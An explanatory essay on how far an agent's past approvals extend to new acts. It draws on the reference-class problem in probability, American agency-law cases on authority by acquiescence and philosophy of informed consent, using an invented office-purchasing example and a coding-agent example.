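# Extending Past Approvals to Similar Acts: The Reference-Class Problem

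## Why an approved act does not settle which other acts are permitted

An *agent* is a person or program that acts for someone else, such as an employee who orders office supplies, a broker who sells a client's shares, or software that books travel and sends messages for its users. The *principal* is the person or body the agent acts for, and whose permission counts. Principals seldom write out a full list of what their agents may do. They approve acts one at a time, and eventually the agent, an auditor or a court has to work out what those approvals cover. A new act resembles the approved ones in some respects and differs from them in others, and approving an act does not specify which respects matter. The common view that approvals cover "similar" acts therefore does not settle which new acts are permitted. Philosophers of probability have worked on a closely related problem since the nineteenth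 century, and they now call it the reference-class problem.

### An invented purchasing example

In an invented example, an agent proposes orders and an office manager approves or rejects each one. The manager has approved all 40 orders so far: 30 refundable orders from supplier A, the largest for $400; 8 refundable orders from supplier B, the largest for $50; and 2 non-refundable orders from A, the largest for $90. The agent now proposes a non-refundable order from B for $2,500.

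The new order resembles the approved ones in some ways and differs in others. It is another purchase, the manager has bought from B eight times without trouble, and she has accepted non-refundable terms twice. But she has never accepted those terms from B, and the price is more than six times that of the largest order she has approved and fifty times that of the largest from B. In the whole history, she has spent at most $180 on non-refundable orders.

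Most arguments in such cases are about five *features*, or respects in which one can compare acts: the type of action (such as a purchase or the deletion of a file), the *counterparty* (the person or system on the other side, here the supplier), the amount, reversibility and context. A *reversible act* is one whose effects someone can undo with little effort or expense, such as a refundable order. Context includes anything else that might affect the principal's decision, such as the date, the state of the budget or what the goods are for. Like a plain purchase log, the example gives no context.

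The manager's *approval* applies to a *particular act*, a single dated event. Suppose that on 3 March she approved a refundable $60 order of printer paper from supplier A. That event fits many descriptions, such as "buying paper", "buying from A", "spending under $100" and "buying something in March". Each of these is a *type of act*, a description that many events can fit. To extend her approval to another order, someone has to choose one of these descriptions, and the manager did not choose any.

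### The reference-class problem in probability

A *reference class* is the group of past cases from which someone draws a conclusion about a new case. The English logician John Venn described the problem of choosing such a group in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a certain John Smith will live another year. No table has an entry for John Smith himself, so the insurer looks up how men like him have fared. Venn supposed that 98 in 100 men of thirty survive the year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. John Smith is a man of thirty who lives in India and has cancer. Venn thought that inspecting him could not settle which figure applies, because he belongs equally to all of these groups and to indefinitely many more.

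The problem is mild if the groups nest inside one another. The insurer moves to narrower groups, whose members are more like John Smith, and stops when too few cases remain to give a stable average. The problem is worse if the groups merely overlap. Venn imagined that nine in ten English people suffer harm from living in Madeira, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis benefit from it. Both figures can be true, but they support opposite conclusions about whether an Englishman with tuberculosis should go. Venn granted that in practice people would consider the man's tuberculosis and ignore his birthplace. He added that this choice draws on knowledge of illness that neither figure contains.

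Most later writers start from a rule that the philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave in *Probability and Induction*, a chapter of his 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*. The rule is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. In his example, a doctor treating a forty-year-old man with tuberculosis should look at the death rate among forty-year-old men with the disease, and a cautious doctor will take an X-ray to narrow the class further. Reichenbach defends the rule on the grounds that it leads to more correct predictions. If half the cases in a group have a certain outcome, always betting on that outcome wins half the time. If the group can be split into two equal parts where the outcome's rates are one quarter and three quarters, betting on the more likely result in each part wins 75% of the time. A split that leaves the rates unchanged gains nothing, so the doctor may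 ignore the first letter of the patient's name.

For the $2,500 order, the rule's two requirements, narrowness and reliable statistics, conflict. The narrow class that fits the order best, non-refundable orders from B, has no members and so no statistics. The next wider classes are orders from B and non-refundable orders, and as in the Madeira example, neither contains the other.

Reichenbach thought that in such a position one could only go and collect cases from the overlap. Thorn, in *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, argues that one can often do better. His method forms pairs, with one member from each class, and keeps only the pairs in which both members have the property of interest or both lack it. The share of the surviving pairs that have the property is the estimate for someone who belongs to both classes. If the rates in the two classes are r₁ and r₂,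 the estimate is

r₁r₂ / (r₁r₂ + (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)).

Thorn gives the example of Robert, a tenant whose flat is south-facing and on the third floor. Car ownership is 60% among tenants in south-facing flats and 40% among those on the third floor. The formula gives a 50% chance that Robert owns a car, which seems reasonable.

Approvals are a harder test for Thorn's formula. If the manager in the example had refused a few orders, approving 80% of those from B and 70% of the non-refundable ones, the formula would give about 90% for a non-refundable order from B, higher than either rate alone. That is reasonable if each rate is a separate sign that she is easy-going. But she may have accepted orders from B because she could return them, and accepted non-refundable terms because she trusts A. Both rates could then be high even though she would refuse a non-refundable order from B. Thorn allows that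 informative statistics about such orders would take priority over his estimate, but here there are none, and the reasons behind the two rates matter more than the rates.

Even a careful judge who forms a degree of belief about this one order, instead of counting past cases, may not escape the problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek (2007) argues that versions of the other main accounts of probability face their own form of it, including the account on which a probability is a person's degree of belief. In his view, the versions that avoid the problem leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's conduct.

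Hájek divides the problem in two. The metaphysical question is whether an event has a probability of its own, apart from any class. He dissolves this question by treating every probability as conditional, the probability of one thing given another. The epistemological question is which condition a person should reason from, and he concedes that this one remains. In the purchasing case, "the chance of a refusal, given an order from B" and "the chance of a refusal, given non-refundable terms" can both be well defined, and the agent still has to act on one of them. A similarity score, a single number for how alike two orders are, would hide this choice in the weights somebody gives to the features.

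### What 40 approvals show about the next order

Suppose that the agent goes ahead and counts anyway. Medical statisticians have a formula for the situation in which nothing has gone wrong yet. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive it for small trials of new treatments, in which even a fairly common side effect may fail to appear. Let every case have the same unknown chance π of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance that n cases in a row all go well is then (1 − π)ⁿ. How large could π be before such a run became a one-in-twenty surprise? Setting (1 − π)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving gives

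π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

which is the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval. For the office, "going wrong" means a refusal. With 40 approvals the bound is about 7%. If the manager were disposed to refuse 7% of all orders, an unbroken run of 40 approvals would come up only about one time in twenty.

The new order belongs to several classes at once, and the bound depends on which of them one counts.

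| Class that includes the new order | Approved orders in the class | Largest approved amount | 95% upper bound on the refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All orders | 40 | $400 | 7% |
| Orders from B | 8 | $50 | 31% |
| Non-refundable orders | 2 | $90 | 78% |
| Non-refundable orders from B | 0 | none | no bound |
| Orders above $400 | 0 | none | no bound |

Every line of the table is calculated correctly from the same 40 approvals, but the percentages are ceilings, and the true refusal rate may be far lower. A manager who would never refuse anything would also approve two orders out of two, so the 78% means only that two approvals cannot rule out a manager who refuses most non-refundable orders. For a run of n approvals, with n above 30, the ceiling is roughly 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urge doctors to remember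 this shortcut when they read of an operation with no complications so far. It gives 7.5% for the 40 orders but 150% for the two non-refundable ones, so small classes need the exact formula.

Reichenbach's rule requires reliable statistics, and the formula shows roughly how many approvals that would take. Carter and Woolson solve it for sample size when planning a trial. Applied here, the same method gives 29 approvals without a refusal to bring the ceiling on the refusal rate under 10%, and 59 to bring it under 5%. The manager has seen eight orders from B. Carter and Woolson also warn against calling a treatment harmless because a small trial found no harm, and the same caution applies to an agent who has not yet been refused.

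A more serious problem than small numbers is that the formula holds only if the new case comes from the same source as the old ones and has the same chance of going wrong. That is a reasonable working assumption for the next patient in a trial, recruited in the same way as the others, but it is the point in dispute for the $2,500 order. The agent picked the 40 past orders, and three quarters of them were refundable orders from A, so they are not a random sample from a pool that also contained large non-refundable orders.

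Suppose one manager approves every order, and another approves only refundable orders and non-refundable orders under $100. Both would approve all 40 proposals, but only the first would approve the $2,500 order. No statistic computed from the 40 approvals can tell the two managers apart, so the 7% applies only to orders from the same mix as before. It is also doubtful that the approvals are independent. If the 30 refundable orders from A were one standing order for paper, which the manager considered once and then approved automatically, those 30 approvals are closer to one decision than to thirty.

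Venn also noticed that if English consumptives can insure themselves under either heading, they will choose the cheaper one, which makes the tables behind both rates unreliable. An agent who knows which kinds of order the manager readily approves can similarly present a doubtful purchase as one of those kinds.

### Whether the principal would approve, and whether the principal has permitted it

A refusal rate, even a good one, helps predict what the manager would say if the agent asked her. Whether she has already permitted the order is a separate question. Permission depends on what the principal has done, through instructions, approvals and perhaps silence, and on how far those reach. The set of acts that an approval or a grant of authority covers is its *scope*. Predicted approval and permission often go together, so people infer one from the other, but either can occur without the other.

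Suppose the manager has told the agent to ask before spending more than $1,000. She badly needs the goods and would almost certainly approve the $2,500 order within a minute, but an agent who places it without asking still exceeds the permission. Now suppose she has instead signed a note allowing orders of up to $5,000 from either supplier, on any terms, and the office has since had a bad quarter. She would refuse if the agent asked today, but an agent who relies on the note without knowing about the bad quarter still acts with permission.

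There is some case for letting an agent act on a forecast that the principal would approve. Asking takes time, the agent is there to serve the principal's wishes, and a manager seems to lose nothing from an order she would have approved anyway. If she has never refused a certain kind of order, asking may become a formality, and both sides may know it. Agency law gives this view some support, since a principal who goes along with certain acts may authorise similar ones by doing so.

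One objection to acting on the forecast is that the manager bears the risk. Reichenbach compared anyone who acts on a probability to a gambler, for whom betting on the likelier outcome wins most often over a long series of bets but guarantees nothing about the next one. That is a good reason for a gambler to bet his own money, but an agent who places the order on a 93% forecast is betting $2,500 of the manager's money, with no refund if the forecast fails. She may be willing to run that risk, but a record of what she approved when asked does not show that she has agreed to it. A principal who keeps a decision for herself can still refuse for a reason the record would not have revealed, or for no reason.

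The 40 approvals are also harder to interpret as permission than as data for a forecast. Each yes is evidence that the manager will approve the next request. But the agent asked every time, and this history could reflect either growing trust in the agent's judgement or a settled arrangement in which the agent asks first and the manager decides. On the second interpretation, a forty-first yes would be more evidence of what the manager likes to buy, but the agent would be no freer to buy without asking than on the first day.

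## The legal rule that approved acts authorise similar acts

Agency law determines when the acts of one person, the agent, bind another, the principal. Judges have often had to decide whether a principal who went along with some of an agent's acts thereby permitted a further one. American judges have a written rule for this in section 43 of the *Restatement of Agency*, under which a principal's acquiescence in a series of the agent's acts "indicates authorization to perform similar acts in the future". Acquiescence is acceptance without objection, and *authority by acquiescence* is authority that a court infers from the principal's acceptance of earlier acts.

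The American Law Institute, a private association of judges, lawyers and academics, wrote the Restatement to summarise the case law of the American states. It is not a statute, but courts adopt its wording when they find it persuasive. Section 43 appeared in the first edition (1933) and the second (1958). In *Central Surety & Insurance Corporation v. O. & S. Wholesale Company*, Justice Butler (1937) quoted the section in full for the Supreme Court of Arkansas and accepted it as correct, though the party who relied on it lost.

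Section 43 treats accepting one act differently from accepting a series. Suppose an agent does something that its instructions might reasonably include, and the principal learns of it and does not object. The principal's silence indicates that the instructions did include it. If the instructions clearly did not include it, the silence indicates *affirmance*, meaning that the principal adopts the act after the event. Affirmance covers only that act. For permission to extend to similar future acts, the section requires the principal to have accepted a series. Even then, the series only "indicates" permission, so other evidence can outweigh it. It can still be strong evidence. The judges in *Kansas Educational Ass'n v. McMahan*, who relied on section 43, thought that long acquiescence in an agent's use of the disputed power was perhaps the best indirect proof of authority.

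Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an agent has *actual authority* when it reasonably believes, from what the principal has said and done, that the principal wishes it to act as it does. The Restatement has no separate rule about a series of acts. Its section on the scope of actual authority, reproduced in Open Casebook's teaching text *Agency* (2025), covers acts that the principal's words or conduct designate or imply, and acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. If the agent knows what the principal means, that meaning governs. Otherwise, the agent's authority depends on how a reasonable person in its position would understand the principal, given the context and the agent's duty of loyalty. Someone hired to drive a parcel across the country may therefore buy petrol on the principal's account. But a lawyer who handled a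 client's tax and estate planning had no authority to sign an arbitration agreement in the client's hospital admission form.

In the purchasing example, the older test is whether a non-refundable $2,500 order is similar to the 40 orders the office manager approved. The newer test is whether a reasonable agent who knew about those approvals would believe that she wants this order placed. The newer test doesn't use the word "similar", but an agent who relies on past approvals still has to explain why they bear on the new act, a problem that judges worked through in the older cases.

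### Why authority to collect interest did not extend to the loan itself

Pennsylvania judges faced the question repeatedly in mortgage cases of the 1920s and 1930s, and the facts are similar enough to show which differences mattered. An investor lends money on a property through a local lawyer or estate agent, and the borrower makes all payments at this intermediary's office. The intermediary forwards the interest but steals the repayments of the loan itself. When the theft is discovered, either the borrower has to pay twice or the investor loses the money, depending largely on whether the intermediary had the investor's authority to collect. Lenders also call the sum lent the "principal", so "capital" is a clearer name for it.

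The simplest case involved no accepted repayments. In 1925 a couple needed $3,400 to finish buying a house, and a lawyer named Hetrick obtained it from an investor. She understood that he would collect the interest for her, and nobody mentioned the capital. Hetrick told the couple to pay everything at his office. Over more than eight years they repaid $3,000 of the capital, while he sent the investor her interest by his own cheques and never told her about the capital payments. Justice Drew (1934), writing for the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania in *Judith v. Dicola*, held that authority to collect interest gives no authority to collect capital, so the couple still owed the full sum. Their testimony that Hetrick had told them to pay him did not help, because an agent cannot establish his own authority by claiming it.

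Collecting interest and collecting capital look very alike, since the same man takes money from the same borrowers, at the same office and under the same mortgage. If both are described as "collecting money due on the mortgage", eight years of accepted interest payments would seem to authorise him to collect the capital too. Drew treated the distinction as settled and did not argue for it. Judge Henderson had given a reason in the earlier case of *Mynick v. Bickings*. He thought investors would be in a precarious position if using a lawyer now and then to make loans and collect interest, and in special cases capital, gave that lawyer authority to collect the capital of all their loans.

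Collecting interest and collecting capital also expose the lender to different losses. A year's interest on a $10,000 mortgage at 5 per cent is $500, and after the borrower pays that interest, the lender is still owed the whole loan. An intermediary who collects the capital holds twenty times as much. A lender also notices within months if the interest stops, but may not notice for years that the capital has gone. Hetrick and several of the other intermediaries kept paying interest on money they had already stolen, so the payments those lenders accepted hid the theft.

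The borrowers had a better argument if the lender had already accepted some capital through the intermediary. In the Pennsylvania Superior Court's *Murray v. Raniszewski* (1932), an estate agent named Boyle had arranged a $2,800 loan for the buyers of a house. He passed on capital repayments of $500, $100 and $200, and the lenders kept them. In March 1927 he sent a fourth, of $200, but the lenders returned it because they did not want repayment in small amounts. Boyle kept that money, told the buyers nothing and stole everything they paid towards the capital from then on. By September 1931 the buyers thought they had cleared the debt, but the lenders had received only $800. The judges ruled that the lenders had not made Boyle their agent for collecting capital by accepting three payments, so the buyers had to bear the loss.

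Hetrick had also placed loans for a second investor, over about twelve years, and she too sued a borrower whose money he had taken. She admitted under cross-examination that "in some cases" he had collected capital from other borrowers and she had accepted it. Drew (1934), in *Brientnall v. Peters*, accepted that approval of a series of acts may support an inference of authority to do others of the same kind, but only if the acts are repeated often enough and closely enough in time. The testimony did not show how many collections there had been or when they happened, so there might have been only two, ten or twelve years apart. The borrower had the burden of proving that Hetrick had authority to collect capital, so these gaps counted against the borrower, and the investor won.

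Drew's contrast between two and two dozen makes sense statistically. By Carter and Woolson's formula, the ceiling on the refusal rate is 78% after two acceptances, as it was for the manager's two non-refundable orders, and about 12% after 24. The dates also matter, because two acceptances ten years apart could easily be separate favours, whereas a lender who accepts capital every few months probably has a settled practice. Only a settled practice is much evidence of what the lender will do at the next collection.

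### When accepted repayments were enough

Borrowers did win some of these cases. In *Colonial Trust Co. v. Davis*, Justice Frazer (1922) considered a company in Reading that made all its loans around Wilkes-Barre through a man named Larned, lending $253,000 in about fourteen years. When Larned sent the company interest, he often included capital, and the company generally accepted it, even before it was due. The company had no other office in Wilkes-Barre where borrowers could pay. A jury found that Larned had authority to collect the capital, and Frazer let the verdict stand. He added that without this history, employing Larned to make loans, draw up the papers and attend to the settlement would not have been enough to show that authority.

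In the disputed act in that case, Larned had the borrowers take out a new, larger mortgage and held back enough of the money to pay off the old one. Frazer treated this as another receipt of capital, because what Larned was allowed to receive mattered more than how the money reached him. It could also have been described as refinancing, and so as a new kind of act.

In *Dobbs v. Zink* (Frazer, 1927), the investor was a doctor who lived nine miles from his lawyer, Uber. Over sixteen years the doctor lent about $30,000 through Uber, who repeatedly collected capital and often kept it until he could lend it again. Uber sent him statements listing the capital collected, and the doctor did not object. Frazer held that a jury could infer authority from this course of dealing.

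The shortest history of approvals that succeeded was in *Williams v. Cook* (Sadler, 1927). Williams sold some coal land and took a $10,000 mortgage for part of the price. The buyer, Cook, paid $2,000 and then $3,000 of the capital to Williams's lawyer, Wegley. Williams received the money without objecting and recorded on the public register that Cook had paid half the debt. Cook later sent Wegley another $4,600 in three payments, which Wegley stole. Justice Sadler ruled that those payments counted against the debt, and that if Williams disliked the arrangement, he should have disowned it or warned Cook.

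A lawyer named Wegley, apparently the same man, also appears in *Borland v. Wible* (Trexler, 1928). The owners of a mortgaged property produced many cheques that had gone to the lender over about six years. All were for interest except two, dated a year apart, which mentioned capital. Judge Trexler called these two "a slim foundation" for a course of conduct. Nobody had shown what they were for, and Wegley might have been acting for the borrower.

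| Case | Capital the lender had already accepted | The intermediary's other work for the lender | Result on authority to collect capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Murray v. Raniszewski* | Three payments on the same loan, $800 in all | None | Not proved |
| *Brientnall v. Peters* | "Some" payments on other loans, at unknown dates | Placed loans and collected interest for about 12 years | Not proved |
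| *Borland v. Wible* | Two cheques, circumstances unclear | Made investments and collected interest for some years | Not proved |
| *Williams v. Cook* | Two payments on the same loan, $5,000 in all | Acted as his lawyer in the sale and invested other money | Proved |
| *Colonial Trust v. Davis* | Regular payments on many loans | Made all its local loans for about 14 years | Jury's finding of authority upheld |
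| *Dobbs v. Zink* | Repeated payments on many loans | Placed loans for 16 years | Enough evidence for a jury |

The number of accepted payments does not explain these results. The lenders in the Murray case accepted three payments and won, while Williams accepted two and lost. In both cases the accepted payments came from the same borrower, on the same loan and through the same man as the disputed ones, so the acts were about as similar as they could be.

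The judges in the Murray case attributed the difference to the intermediary's position. Wegley was the lender's own lawyer, invested money for him and held repayments for reinvestment. Boyle had found the loan at the buyers' request and had never represented the lenders in any other business. He signed receipts in his own name, and the lenders paid him about 25 cents when he forwarded the interest. The judges thought it more reasonable to see him as the buyers' representative. On that view, the lenders had accepted money that the buyers sent by messenger, which shows nothing about whether they had authorised the messenger. An earlier act supports an inference of authority only if the agent did it on the principal's behalf.

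The cases also differ in who was deciding. In the Colonial Trust and Dobbs cases, the judges decided only that a jury could reasonably find authority, not that it had to. In the Murray case, the appeal judges, when asked to reconsider, said that the lower court had not abused its discretion. The table therefore doesn't establish an exact threshold. The judges agreed that a few scattered acceptances were too few and that fourteen years of regular ones were enough, but they never fixed a number in between.

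They disagreed more about whether dealings with one borrower could count for another. In the Mynick case, the court treated each loan as an independent transaction that gave the lawyer no power to act in the next one. Frazer relied on a general course of dealing across many borrowers, and Drew left room for this in principle when he asked how many other collections there had been. These positions are compatible if the question is whether the lender had a practice. Hundreds of thousands of dollars lent and repaid through one office show a practice, while a few separate loans that the lender considered one at a time do not.

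### The principal has to know what it is accepting

The difficulty in the Arkansas insurance case was deciding which earlier acts belonged in the series. In November 1935 a wholesaler wanted a fidelity bond, which is insurance against theft by an employee, to cover a new hire. The insurer's local agent, Holman, sent off the application and told the wholesaler it was covered from that day. Insurers call such a temporary promise a binder. A week later the employee disappeared with the wholesaler's car and several hundred dollars. Holman claimed he had been issuing binders of this kind for ten years. The wholesaler argued that the insurer's general agent, the firm above Holman, had known and consented.

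Butler reviewed the earlier transactions. Holman had permission to issue the casualty insurance binders, and his written power of attorney expressly covered the class of bond he had executed for a city official. He had told the general agent about one fidelity binder, but it was for a different insurer and came after the disputed one. He had also originated three fidelity bonds for the right insurer, but there was no good evidence that the general agent knew he had promised temporary cover on them. When the lawyers asked Holman to look for letters in his files, he refused. Butler concluded that nothing in the record amounted to a series, and the insurer did not have to pay.

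The remaining class, fidelity binders for this insurer that the general agent knew about, was empty, like the class of non-refundable orders from supplier B. But Butler had more reason to prefer the narrow class than the office agent has. The insurer had divided bonds into classes in Holman's power of attorney and required him to get separate written permission for any class not listed, whereas the office manager has made no such division. When a principal has already sorted acts into kinds, a court has good reason to use those kinds in deciding which acts are similar.

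Butler contrasted the case with an earlier one in which an insurer's local agent had promised immediate fire cover on two lots of cotton. Fire destroyed one lot before the agent delivered the policy. The agent had authority in that case because the insurer had known of and accepted many such promises over several years. The two agents did much the same thing, but the results differed because of what their principals knew.

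A principal may also know about an act under one description and not another. The general agent knew that Holman had sent in three applications but not that he had promised cover in the meantime, so accepting the applications did not approve the promises. The same problem nearly decided Miller (1940), in *Federal Land Bank v. Union Bank & Trust Co*. A lawyer named Webber collected money for the Federal Land Bank. When a cheque was payable to the Land Bank, he signed its name on the back, paid the cheque into his own account and sent the Land Bank a personal cheque. He eventually kept some of the money, and the Land Bank sued the bank where he had his account. The Land Bank argued that it had seen only Webber's personal cheques and might have assumed that the original cheques were payable to him.

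Correspondence about a cheque for $44.42 defeated this argument. In September 1935 a court clerk told the Land Bank that Webber had endorsed the cheque in the bank's name. The bank asked Webber for the money, accepted his personal cheque and raised no objection to the endorsement. The disputed cheques all came later. Justice Miller, for the Supreme Court of Iowa, quoted the rule in section 43 and held that this evidence, together with more circumstantial evidence, allowed the trial judge to find that the Land Bank knew of Webber's practice and had acquiesced in it. The correspondence was important because it showed that the bank understood a practice that had gone on for years.

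Iowa's judges used the rule again in *Fort Dodge Creamery v. Commercial State Bank* (1987). Three companies had hired a farm manager to sell their grain, and objected when his bank let him endorse their cheques and pay them into his own account. The court relied first on his contract, which required him to collect the proceeds, keep his 7½ per cent and send on the remainder. He could hardly do that without cashing the cheques. The companies alleged a contrary oral agreement. The judges answered that the parties had followed the written procedure for much of the period, and that nobody had repudiated it even though an officer of all three companies knew of it by August 1983 at the latest. The accepted acts mainly confirmed one reading of the written contract, which is easier than using them to create permission where none existed, as the borrowers in the mortgage cases were trying to do.

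Once a principal knows of an act, silence can count as approval. In *Vanciel v. Kumle*, the Supreme Court of California treated a bank's inaction for more than a year, when it knew of the payments, as equivalent to assent. In *Buck v. Henry*, a Pennsylvania court held that a lender who heard from a borrower about a payment to the lender's attorney had a duty to say so if he had not authorised it. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, makes a principal liable for an act someone else did in its name only if the principal consciously decided to approve the act with full knowledge of the relevant events.

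The American Law Institute asks for more when the agent has a personal interest, for example if it wants to sell its own goods to the principal. The agent must disclose the facts that would reasonably affect the principal's judgement. The principal must also consent either to a specific act or to acts "of a specified type" that one could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. Because somebody has to state the type, an agent who stands to gain cannot point to a few deals the principal accepted and choose a description that fits the next one.

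### Applying the tests to the office manager

Under the cases, a court considers whether the earlier acts were of the same kind as the new one, whether there were enough of them, whether they came close enough together, whether the principal knew about them, and whether the party claiming the authority has proved all this. In *Dobbs v. Zink*, Frazer made clear that this party must prove the extent of the authority as well as its existence.

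The purchasing agent has very strong evidence of the manager's knowledge, since the manager saw every order before it went out. Its evidence is weak on most of the other points. Only two orders were non-refundable, neither was from B, and the log gives no dates. The agent can still describe all 40 orders as "buying things from approved suppliers", much as a borrower could describe all payments as money due on the mortgage. The Pennsylvania judges did not treat authority to collect interest as authority to collect capital, although both fit that description, and the difference in what the lender stood to lose is a good reason for their rule. A refundable $50 order and a non-refundable $2,500 order differ in the same way. Since the agent has to prove its authority, the doubt counts against it.

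A more basic difficulty is that the agent asked before every order. Most of the lenders in these cases learned what the intermediary had done only afterwards and did not object, which is better evidence that a principal is content for the agent to act alone.

The Colonial Trust case contains both patterns. The company let Larned collect capital without asking it first, but when a borrower had paid in full, it sent Larned a new power of attorney to cancel that mortgage on the public register. The court inferred a general authority to collect from the first practice. Nobody asked it to infer a general authority to cancel mortgages from the second, and that inference would have been odd, because the company granted that power one mortgage at a time.

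The wording of section 43 does not distinguish between acts the principal approved beforehand and acts it accepted afterwards. If a manager has approved the same $60 order of paper thirty times without a question, an agent might reasonably conclude that she no longer cares whether it asks. Under the newer Restatement, this would be a question about what she wants, and a remark such as "you needn't check with me about paper" would settle it. Without such a remark, the agent has some case for ordering the paper but very little for the $2,500 order.

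Under the third Restatement, actual authority of this kind also ends when the agent should reasonably conclude from the circumstances that the principal would no longer assent. Boyle might have believed he had permission after the lenders accepted three payments, but he could not have believed it after they returned the fourth. A refusal can therefore end the permission an agent inferred from earlier approvals, rather than merely counting as one instance against them.

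### What outsiders could reasonably believe

Most of these disputes were between a principal and an outsider, such as a borrower or a bank, and an outsider can win without showing that the principal permitted anything. *Apparent authority* exists if a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief is traceable to the principal's words or conduct. Whether the agent actually had permission depends on the dealings between principal and agent.

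The two came together in *Bronson v. Chappell*, a nineteenth-century decision of the United States Supreme Court. Bronson, who lived in New York, sold land in Wisconsin through an agent named Bostwick. Bronson wrote on the draft contract that Bostwick could take the first payment and that later ones should go to New York. The buyers still made two later payments to Bostwick, who became insolvent without passing them on. Justice Swayne reviewed dozens of letters between the agent and Bronson or Bronson's attorney, many of which authorised or acknowledged collections. He also relied on an 1860 exchange in which Bronson had explained that the purpose of a similar note was to make buyers pay the cost of getting the money to New York.

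Swayne stated the principle broadly. If an agent has done business in certain cases, the law implies that he may do "the like business" in others, until those concerned learn that the principal has withdrawn the authority. He then gave two grounds for deciding against Bronson. The first was that Bostwick had authority to take the payments, and the second was that, even if he did not, Bronson's conduct had justified the buyers in believing that he did. Either ground was enough to protect the buyers, but only the first is relevant to what Bronson permitted.

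Later judges distinguished the two grounds by what the outsider needed to have known. In the Dobbs case, Frazer held that authority implied from a course of dealing is real authority, so the borrowers did not need to have known of the lawyer's earlier collections. An outsider who relies on appearances must have known of them. The wholesale company's other argument therefore failed in Arkansas, because the company had never dealt with Holman before, knew nothing of his earlier binders, and had signed an application addressed to somebody else for a decision.

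Suppose the manager has paid all eight of supplier B's invoices, and B does not know that the agent asked her each time. B might reasonably believe that the agent is free to order, at least for goods and amounts like the earlier ones. If a court agreed, the manager would have to pay B for a further order even though she had never permitted it. The agent would still have breached its duty to stay within its actual authority, so a ruling for B would not show that the agent had permission.

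Cases with outsiders also involve a judgement about who should bear a loss, which has little to do with permission. Pennsylvania judges repeatedly said that when one of two innocent people must suffer for a fraud, it should be the one whose conduct made the fraud possible. In *Mielcuszny v. Rosol* (Kephart, 1934), the borrowers had signed a mortgage with the lender's name left blank and repaid $2,000 to the lawyer who arranged it, believing he was the lender. Justice Kephart held them to what he called "a very strict rule" of proof, partly because they could have protected themselves by asking to see the mortgage and bond.

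The judges in the mortgage cases were partly penalising careless borrowers, which could be a reason to discount those cases as a guide to what a principal has permitted. But the same reasoning applies more strongly to agents. A borrower who wanted to check had to find a lender he might never have met, or insist that a lawyer he trusted show him documents. An agent who is unsure whether its principal would accept an order can usually ask the principal.

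## How broadly to describe the approved act

When a person approves an agent's request, someone still has to work out what the approval covers. Suppose a programmer uses a coding agent, software that writes programs and runs commands on her computer. The agent asks to run `python tests/test_login.py`, a short Python program that checks whether a website's login page works, and she approves. Her approval can be described as permission to run this test file, to run a Python script, or to run a command. An hour later the agent is about to run a different test, and after that a script that empties a folder. Whether she has already permitted either depends on which description we use.

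In the purchasing example, the classes "orders from B" and "non-refundable orders" overlapped, and neither contained the other. The programmer's descriptions nest, with each broader one containing the narrower ones. Reichenbach's advice to prefer the narrowest class does not help here, even though nested classes ought to be the easier case. If someone adds the time, the contents of the file and the state of the computer, the description fits only the act she approved and permits nothing else. "Running a command" permits almost anything a computer can do. A useful permission has to lie somewhere between the two, and we can't tell where from her approval.

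### Consent under one description

Philosophers have mostly encountered this problem in medicine, where patients agree to procedures described to them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a person consents to an act "under a certain description". Its example is a man who lets a doctor touch his testicles as part of a cancer examination. If the doctor touched him for some other purpose, the word "touching" would still describe the act, but the man would not have consented to it.

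The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues in *Informed Consent and Genetic Information* (2001) that consent is tied to a description of what is proposed. She classes consent, like belief and hope, as a "propositional attitude", an attitude that a person takes towards a statement. For consent, the statement describes what somebody proposes to do. A person can believe a statement without believing everything that follows from it, because she may not have noticed what follows. Similarly, O'Neill thinks, consent to a proposal does not automatically transfer to its logical implications, its consequences, or its more specific aspects. In her view, someone who agrees to a genetic test without understanding what a positive result would mean has not consented to receiving the bad news.

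O'Neill's clearest case in *Some limits of informed consent* comes from Alder Hey, a children's hospital in Liverpool. She recounts that some parents who had consented to the removal of tissue objected that they had never consented to the removal of organs. Organs consist of tissue, so removing an organ does fit the description the parents had accepted. O'Neill still holds that the parents were right as a point of logic, because consent to the one did not imply consent to the other.

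O'Neill thinks hospitals can't describe everything in full, because there is always more detail to add and patients can follow only so much. Manson and O'Neill (2007), in *Rethinking Informed Consent in Bioethics*, likewise hold that consent cannot be fully specific and that more specific consent is not always better. O'Neill's remedy is to give people a limited amount of accurate information, an easy way to get more, and an easy way to withdraw. That would suit the programmer, who could look inside a script before approving it and cancel a permission she regretted. But withdrawal does little good once an agent has done something irreversible, and O'Neill concedes that withdrawing consent can't restore her appendix after surgery.

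The argument also faces a difficulty, at least if it is read as an account of what consent permits, because every act is more specific than the description somebody consented to. Neil Manson, O'Neill's co-author, gives an example in a separate chapter, *The Scope of Consent*. A patient lets a clinician take her blood, and the clinician uses a syringe from Scotland. The patient doesn't know this, so she cannot have intended to permit blood-taking with a Scottish syringe. If consent never covered facts the patient was unaware of, the clinician would have wronged her, and everyone who ever acted on another person's consent would have wronged that person.

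Manson's solution distinguishes agreeing to something from permitting it. A patient cannot agree to something she has no idea of, so O'Neill's logic holds for agreement, but she can permit an act that has features she never thought about. The Alder Hey parents certainly had not agreed to the removal of organs. Deciding whether they had permitted it requires some reason for treating organs differently from Scottish syringes.

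Manson argues that whether a person would have refused had she known a fact doesn't fully settle whether that fact matters. He imagines a woman who consents to casual sex with a man who then pesters her for weeks because he took it as the start of a relationship. She would have refused had she known, yet her consent was valid. Manson prefers a test based on the rules that make consent necessary. The descriptions that count are those under which an act would be wrong without consent. For example, puncturing someone's skin requires her permission, but using Scottish goods does not. A person's consent then covers the acts of those kinds that she has the power to permit and intends to permit.

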